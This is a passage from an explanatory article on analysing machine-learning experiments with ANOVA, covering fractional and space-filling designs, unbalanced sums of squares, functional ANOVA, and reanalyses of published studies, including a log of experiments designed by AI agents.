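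Twelve runs give 11 degrees of freedom after the mean, and eight factors leave three for error. An effect then needs an *F* of about 10.1 to pass the 5% test, compared with 3.94 when the error term has 99 degrees of freedom. Kodathala analysed five combinations of accuracy and loss and reports no significant factor in any of them. The smallest of the 40 p-values was 0.050, for image size, and about two in 40 would be expected to fall below that level by chance. The paper names the learning rate as the most influential factor, although the p-values for learning rate range from 0.056 to 0.37.

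The error term was large partly because of an interaction. Validation accuracy was 0% in two runs and 100% in another. According to the published plan, these were the only three runs that combined the higher learning rate with unshuffled data. An analysis with only main effects can't represent that pattern, so part of it goes into the error and part into the main effects. In an L12 array, each estimated main effect includes plus or minus a third of every interaction between two other factors. With eight factors, there are 21 such interactions for each main effect.

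The extreme accuracies also suggest a fault in the measurement. The validation set had equal numbers of frames from both classes, so a network that gives the same answer for every frame should score 50%. A score of 0% or 100% is more likely if validation used frames from only one class, which could happen if the data are sorted by class and the program reads only the first part.

The analysis was also a poor guide to good settings. It predicted that the average of training and validation accuracy would be 1.17 at the best setting, although an accuracy can't exceed 1. Kodathala's final recommended setting reached a validation accuracy of 86.25%, lower than the 89.03% of one of the original 12 runs. Four more runs would have allowed a resolution IV design, which doesn't mix two-factor interactions into the main effects, and a few repeated runs would have given an estimate of noise.

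Researchers may not finish a large design. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, planned 242 configurations, which a computer chose to make the estimates as precise as possible. The plan assumed access to a dedicated GPU cluster, and the researchers ran only 167 configurations. They could still estimate the main effects and 28 two-way interactions, but one factor lost a level.

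### Factors with a range of values

A gate is either present or absent, but a learning rate can take any value in a range, so testing it at two levels can miss a peak between them. A space-filling design spreads the runs over the whole range. The best-known type, the Latin hypercube, divides each factor's range into 32 intervals for 32 runs and places exactly one run in each. A strong orthogonal array also spreads the runs evenly across pairs of factors.

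In *Evaluating Designs for Hyperparameter Tuning in Deep Neural Networks*, Shi, Chiu and Xu (2023) compared such designs on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They varied the learning rate, number of epochs, batch size, dropout rate and number of units per layer in a small network. For each design, they fitted a smooth surface to the accuracies and used it to predict the accuracy at other settings. They tested these predictions on two sets of 243 settings, a grid with three levels per factor and a random Latin hypercube.

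| Design | Runs | Prediction error on the grid | Prediction error on the Latin hypercube | Error on both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level full factorial | 32 | 0.131 | 0.223 | 0.183 |
| Two- and three-level composite | 34 | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.102 |
| Random Latin hypercube | 32 | 0.160 | 0.097 | 0.132 |
| Strong orthogonal array | 32 | 0.118 | 0.068 | 0.097 |

The two-level factorial had by far the largest overall error, although it tested every combination of its levels. The composite design tests only half of those combinations, a resolution V fraction like Sengupta's, and adds 18 runs with three levels per factor. This cut the overall error by almost half. The composite design's result on the grid looks better than it should, because all 34 of its runs are on that grid. The strong orthogonal array had a slightly lower overall error than the composite design, but the difference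 was measured on only one dataset and one small network.

Shi and colleagues measured how well each design predicts accuracy, not how well it separates the effects of components. On-off components have no intermediate values, so a two-level factorial covers all the possibilities. When an experiment includes both on-off and continuous factors, such as an architecture and a learning rate, one compromise based on the composite design is to use two levels for the architecture and at least three for the learning rate.

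## Analysing runs that were not planned as an experiment

Even a fractional design requires new training runs, but many research groups already have thousands of old ones. Tuning programs log every configuration they try, and benchmark papers publish tables with dozens of trained networks. Van Rijn and Hutter (2017) observe in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* that automated tuning has become routine, but that researchers have made less progress in learning anything from it beyond the best settings. An ANOVA of stored runs takes very little computation, which makes it an attractive first step.

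Such runs rarely form a balanced design. A search tries promising combinations repeatedly and drops weak ones early, so some cells have hundreds of runs and others have none. The factors then explain some of the same variation, and an ANOVA can divide this shared variation between them in several ways.

### Three types of sums of squares

Take the invented grid of layer and recipe again, and suppose that a search found the best cell early and spent most of its runs there:

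| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old layer | 76% (2 runs) | 78% (2 runs) |
| New layer | 77% (2 runs) | 81% (14 runs) |

For simplicity, all runs in a cell have the same accuracy. The 16 runs with the new layer average 80.5%, and the four with the old layer average 77.0%. The difference of 3.5 pp is larger than the layer's effect under either recipe (1 pp and 3 pp), because 14 of the 16 runs with the new layer also had the new recipe.

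Write SS(*A* | *B*) for the reduction in the residual sum of squares when factor *A* joins a model that already contains *B*. The three usual types of sums of squares, which Smith and Cribbie (2017), in *Factorial ANOVA with unbalanced data*, trace to a 1934 paper by Yates, differ in what the model already contains:

| Type | Already in the model | Sum of squares for the layer | Estimated effect |
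|---|---|---|---|
| I | Only the factors listed earlier (here none) | SS(layer) = 39.2 | 3.5 pp |
| II | The other main effects | SS(layer \| recipe) = 14.2 | 2.3 pp |
| III | The other main effects and the interactions | SS(layer \| recipe, interaction) = 10.2 | 2.0 pp |

Type I compares the plain averages. Type II compares the layers within each recipe and gives more weight to the recipe with more runs. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs with the old and new layer under one recipe, the weight is $n_1n_2/(n_1+n_2)$, which is 1 for the old recipe and 1.75 for the new one:

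$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1.75 \times 3}{1 + 1.75} = 2.27\ \text{pp}.$$

Type III gives every cell the same weight, however many runs it has, so it recovers the main effect of 2 percentage points. When every cell has the same number of runs, all three types give the same result.

With Type I, the order in which the analyst lists the factors can decide which one looks more important. If the layer comes first, it explains 55% of the variation and the recipe 41%. If the recipe comes first, it explains 76% and the layer 20%. R's built-in ANOVA command uses Type I, according to *Analysis of Unbalanced Data*, a statistics lesson. A drawback of Type III is that the shares need not add up to 100%, and in this log they add up to only 50%.

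Unequal cell sizes can also hide an effect. Shaw and Mitchell-Olds (1993), in *Anova for Unbalanced Data*, give an invented example in which an experimenter clears the neighbours from around five of 11 plants. Three of those five were small to begin with, compared with two of the other six. Clearing has a sum of squares of 35 if it enters the model first (p = 0.58) and 590 after adjustment for initial size (p = 0.051). The Type III sum of squares is 597 (p = 0.050).

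Statisticians disagree about which type to prefer. Smith and Cribbie recommend Type II because it detects main effects more reliably when there is no interaction, and main effects mean little when there is a large interaction. Shaw and Mitchell-Olds recommend Type III when every cell has at least one run. Lane argues in *Unequal Sample Sizes* that the choice depends on why the group sizes differ. If a survey reaches more men than women because the population has more men, weighting by group size makes sense. In a search log, the number of runs in each cell reflects only how the search selected configurations, so Type III is usually the better choice, along with a table of the cell means and the number of runs behind each.

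### Empty cells and failed runs

If a cell is empty, no type of sum of squares can supply the missing information. Lane's extreme example is a study in which everyone on a low-fat diet also exercises and nobody on a high-fat diet does. Comparing two published models that differ in both architecture and recipe has the same problem. Shaw and Mitchell-Olds warn that software will still print Type III results for data with empty cells, even though those results have no reasonable interpretation.

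It also matters why runs are missing. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, 63 of the 75 missing runs used one method of enriching documents, which the researchers dropped after a separate ablation showed no benefit. The other 12 exceeded a time limit. Timeouts are more troublesome because slow settings cause them, and the runs that finish may not be typical of those settings. The remaining 167 runs are too few to estimate all the pairwise interactions together, which would take 232 parameters.

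Analysts sometimes delete runs at random until every cell has the same number. This is valid, but it wastes data, and the answer depends on which runs remain.

### Ten thousand experiments by AI agents

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyses a log of 10,469 experiments. Two AI agents, based on the language models Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed the experiments over 27 days. The task was to recognise collisions and near misses in 1,500 dashcam videos. In each experiment, a frozen pretrained network (the backbone) turned every frame into a list of numbers, and a small trainable network (the encoder) combined the frames over time. The score was average precision (AP), which is 1 if every collision video ranks above all the others.

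Li wanted to know whether the agents were searching for architectures or only tuning hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. The main analysis groups the runs by combination of backbone and encoder, keeps the groups with at least ten runs, and measures how much of the variation in AP lies between groups.

| Runs analysed | Number | Groups | Share explained by architecture | Average share if architecture had no effect |
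|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the last bug fix | 838 | 12 | 94% | 1% |
| Whole campaign | 1,299 | 12 | 79% | 1% |
| Ten sampled from each group | 110 | 11 | 50% | 9% |
| Second dataset | 31 | 17 | 75% | 53% |

(The last column is a new calculation, the number of groups minus one divided by the number of runs minus one. The 17 groups follow from the published shares and *F* values.)

Only 1,337 experiments, 8% of the log, had complete, readable records of their settings, so the 94% comes from those alone. Four bugs also affected the earlier experiments. One led the program to evaluate 8,730 experiments on contaminated data. Two others made it ignore the loss and the pooling method that the agents had specified, so the log recorded settings that never ran, a kind of error that an ANOVA can't detect.

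"Architecture" here mostly means the backbone. All of the 100 best experiments used V-JEPA 2, a backbone pretrained on video, while 92 of the 100 worst used DINOv3, which was pretrained on still images. Among 2,039 experiments with V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explains only 3.5% of the variation. The best AP was 0.92 with V-JEPA 2 and 0.82 with the larger DINOv3. V-JEPA 2 had more chances to produce a high score because it accounts for 53% of all experiments, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

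### How the search changes the shares

Suppose that a log contains two architectures whose average scores differ by *d*, that a fraction *p* of the runs use the better one, and that hyperparameters cause a standard deviation of *s* within each. The architecture's share of the variation is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{p(1-p)d^2}{p(1-p)d^2 + s^2}.$$

With a difference of 10 percentage points, the share can be almost anything:

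| Runs with the better architecture | Standard deviation within each architecture | Architecture's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 pp | 50% |
| 90% | 5 pp | 26% |
| 50% | 1.25 pp | 94% |

A search changes both *p* and *s*. Concentrating on one architecture can raise or lower the share, which is highest when half of the runs use each. Staying close to hyperparameters that already work reduces *s* and raises the share. Li's agents received a list of the best results before each round of proposals, and an automatic program then tried small variations of promising ones, so the hyperparameters in the log probably vary less than they would in a random sample.

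Sampling ten runs from each group makes the groups equal in size, and the drop from 94% to 50% suggests that the imbalance mattered a great deal. The largest groups probably contained many similar runs, which dominated the first calculation. However, the sampled runs still have the hyperparameters that the agents chose. The 50% also depends on which runs were sampled, and averaging over many samples would remove that uncertainty.

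Both calculations attribute to architecture all the variation in performance that it and other settings could both explain, as a Type I analysis does for the factor listed first. The five best configurations all combine V-JEPA 2 with focal loss, which gives difficult examples more weight. If the agents used focal loss more often with V-JEPA 2 than with other backbones, the calculations count part of the benefit of focal loss as an effect of architecture.

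For the second dataset, from a delivery company's vehicles, Li drew 31 configurations at random, so the agents' preferences did not affect the selection. The backbone explains 33% of the variation (p = 0.014), the encoder 16% (p = 0.07) and their interaction 27%. But 17 groups leave only 14 degrees of freedom for error. The interaction's *F* of about 1.7 could easily arise by chance, and even if the scores were random, the three terms together would explain 53% of the variation on average. Omega squared, which corrects for this, is about 45% for both the second dataset and the balanced sample from the first. The agreement may be a coincidence, but both figures are far below 94%.

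The high shares are only weak evidence for Li's claim that the agents searched over architectures, because a share of variance measures what the scores depend on, not how anyone chose the runs. The random configurations gave a total of 75% without any agent. A different backbone, SigLIP2, had the highest average on the second dataset, which is a good reason not to adopt V-JEPA 2 everywhere, but random sampling found this, not the agents.

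### Functional ANOVA

With dozens of settings, some of them continuous, most cells are empty and an ordinary ANOVA is impossible. Functional ANOVA fills the gaps with predictions. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, developed a fast version for runs that a tuning program has already logged:

1. Fit a model $\hat{y}$ that predicts performance from the settings. Hutter and colleagues use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
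2. For each value *v* of setting *j*, average the predictions over all possible values of the other settings. This average, $\hat{a}_j(v)$, is called a marginal.
3. Subtract the overall mean $\hat{a}_0$ to get the main effect, $f_j(v) = \hat{a}_j(v) - \hat{a}_0$. For a pair of settings, also subtract both main effects, which leaves the interaction:
$$f_{jk}(v,w) = \hat{a}_{jk}(v,w) - f_j(v) - f_k(w) - \hat{a}_0.$$
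4. Calculate the variance of each effect over the whole range of settings and divide it by the variance of all predictions.

The averages in step 2 may cover billions of combinations, but a decision tree makes them easy to calculate. It divides the space of settings into boxes and predicts one number for each box, so the exact average is the mean of these numbers, weighted by box size.

Functional ANOVA weights every combination equally, as a Type III analysis does. If the model learns the four cell means in the invented log correctly, functional ANOVA attributes 29% of the variation to the layer, 64% to the recipe and 7% to their interaction, the same shares that a balanced experiment would give.

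However, the results are only as reliable as the predictions. Suppose the two runs with the new layer and the old recipe were missing. A tree that splits the runs by recipe first predicts 76% for the empty cell, because the only runs with the old recipe use the old layer. A tree that splits by layer first predicts 81%, because the only runs with the new layer use the new recipe.

| First split | Prediction for the empty cell | Layer's share | Recipe's share | Interaction |
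|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 76% | 13% | 73% | 13% |
| Layer | 81% | 89% | 6% | 6% |

Both trees fit the 18 remaining runs perfectly. A forest averages over many trees, but averaging doesn't recover the scores of the missing runs.

Hutter and colleagues state that accurate marginals require the model's average error to be low across the whole space of settings. A good fit to the logged runs is not enough, because a search leaves much of the space almost unexplored. Li's agents, for example, tried 2.4% of the 108,000 combinations of discrete settings. Testing the model on new, randomly chosen configurations would show whether its average error is low enough.

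The shares also depend on the range of each setting, as they did in the ResNet-50 grid. A setting looks important if its range includes useless values, and unimportant if most of its range lies on a plateau where performance hardly changes.

### Twelve settings of ResNet-18

*Hyperparameter Importance for Image Classification by Residual Neural Networks* (Sharma, van Rijn and colleagues, 2019), an early application to image classifiers, shows both effects. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on ten datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of skin-cancer images. They varied twelve training settings and kept the architecture fixed. For each dataset they drew 200 configurations at random, so no search for good settings biased the sample.

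Weight decay, momentum and the initial learning rate explained the most variation, and the number of epochs ranked fifth. The range for epochs went up to 200, but in many runs accuracy levels off long before that. Sharma and colleagues therefore also compared the highest and lowest points of each marginal, which put the learning rate first and the number of epochs second. For some datasets they had trained for at most 50 or 100 epochs and relied on the forest to predict that accuracy would stay level up to 200.

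Random crops and flips were among the least important settings, although augmentation helped a great deal in the early CIFAR-10 baselines. Functional ANOVA averages over good and bad configurations alike, and the learning rate ranged from 0.000001 to 0.1 or 1, depending on the dataset, so many of the networks hardly learned anything. Augmentation can't help those networks. On CIFAR-10 the best configuration reached 93.29%, while no marginal exceeded 80%. Sharma and colleagues suggest ablation for measuring what helps a network that already works well.

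The interactions were small. The learning rate and the number of epochs, for instance, had an interaction of at most 2.6% on any dataset. Shuffling the training pictures had little effect on most datasets but was very important on four of them, so averaging over all ten datasets would have hidden this difference.

### Two benchmarks of aerial and satellite pictures

*Design Choices That Matter* (Gholami Shiri, Tuba and colleagues, August 2026) applied functional ANOVA to two published benchmarks of networks that give aerial and satellite pictures one or more labels, such as water and forest. The benchmarks cover seven datasets each and share six.

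The earlier benchmark has 48 models, which combine eight convolutional architectures, two ways of using ImageNet weights (frozen or fine-tuned) and three ways of producing the labels (the network itself or one of two tree-based classifiers). The other has 20 models, which combine ten architectures, including transformers, with pretrained or random starting weights. Gholami Shiri and colleagues grouped the datasets by which choices mattered most:

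| Models | Datasets | Training and test pictures | Most important choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | BigEarthNet-19, BigEarthNet-43, MLRSNet | 109,151 to 590,326 | Fine-tuning |
| 48 | UCM, AID | 2,100 and 3,000 | Several, none dominant |
| 48 | Ankara, DFC-15 | 216 and 3,341 | Architecture, and its interaction with fine-tuning |
| 20 | BigEarthNet-19, BigEarthNet-43 | 590,326 | Architecture |
| 20 | UCM, AID | 2,100 and 3,000 | Pretrained weights |
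| 20 | DFC-15, PlanetUAS, MLRSNet | 3,341 to 109,151 | Architecture, pretrained weights and their interaction |

Among the 48 models, a single choice explains more than 80% of the variation on some datasets, and the three-way interaction is close to zero. Among the 20 models, the individual choices explain a median of about 40% of it, and the interaction explains 8 to 20%. On DFC-15, fine-tuning helped some architectures but made the VGG networks worse, so its average effect would be a poor guide to choosing a network.

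Both benchmarks are complete grids with one result per cell, so ordinary ANOVA would have given exact shares without a forest. The forests add their own error. For the 20 models, the typical forest reproduces 83% of the variation in the results used to fit it, and the missing 17% is about as large as the interaction the study reports. Neither method can separate the highest-order interaction from seed noise.

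Gholami Shiri and colleagues link the groups to the size of the datasets. Pretrained weights plausibly matter more when there are few training pictures, but AID and DFC-15 are almost the same size and fall into different groups in both benchmarks. The datasets also differ in resolution and number of labels, and the two BigEarthNet datasets contain the same pictures with different labels, so seven datasets are too few to identify the cause. The shares don't measure how much the scores varied overall. On Ankara, all 48 models scored within a narrow range, so even a choice with a large share made little practical difference.

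### When old runs support a causal conclusion

A training log is in one respect better evidence than most observational data, because a program can record everything that a training run depends on: its settings, code, data, hardware and random seed. Medical records are less complete, and patients who choose a treatment may differ from other patients in ways that nobody recorded. If two groups of runs match in everything except one setting, the difference between their results estimates the effect of that setting, regardless of who chose the runs or why.

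A complete grid provides such matches by design, and random sampling provides them on average. The benchmark of 48 models can therefore support the conclusion that fine-tuning improved results on BigEarthNet, for these architectures and with the rest of the recipe fixed. The experiment by Sharma and colleagues can support conclusions about average effects within the ranges they sampled. Both still need repeated runs to rule out chance as the cause of the smaller effects.

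A search log may contain few matched runs, and selection can distort even those. If an option has an unlucky first run, the search may never try it again, so its average stays too low. An option with a lucky first run gets more runs, which correct its average. Software updates during a search can also coincide with a change in the options it chooses. Li's agents, for example, first proposed V-JEPA 2 about a week before the bug fixes began. Without matched runs from before and after an update, the log is only useful for deciding what to test.

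A small test of this kind could cross two backbones, two encoders, two losses and two learning rates, with three seeds per combination, for a total of 48 runs. Li's experiments took three to ten minutes each, so the test would need at most eight GPU-hours, compared with the 3,227 that the agents used.
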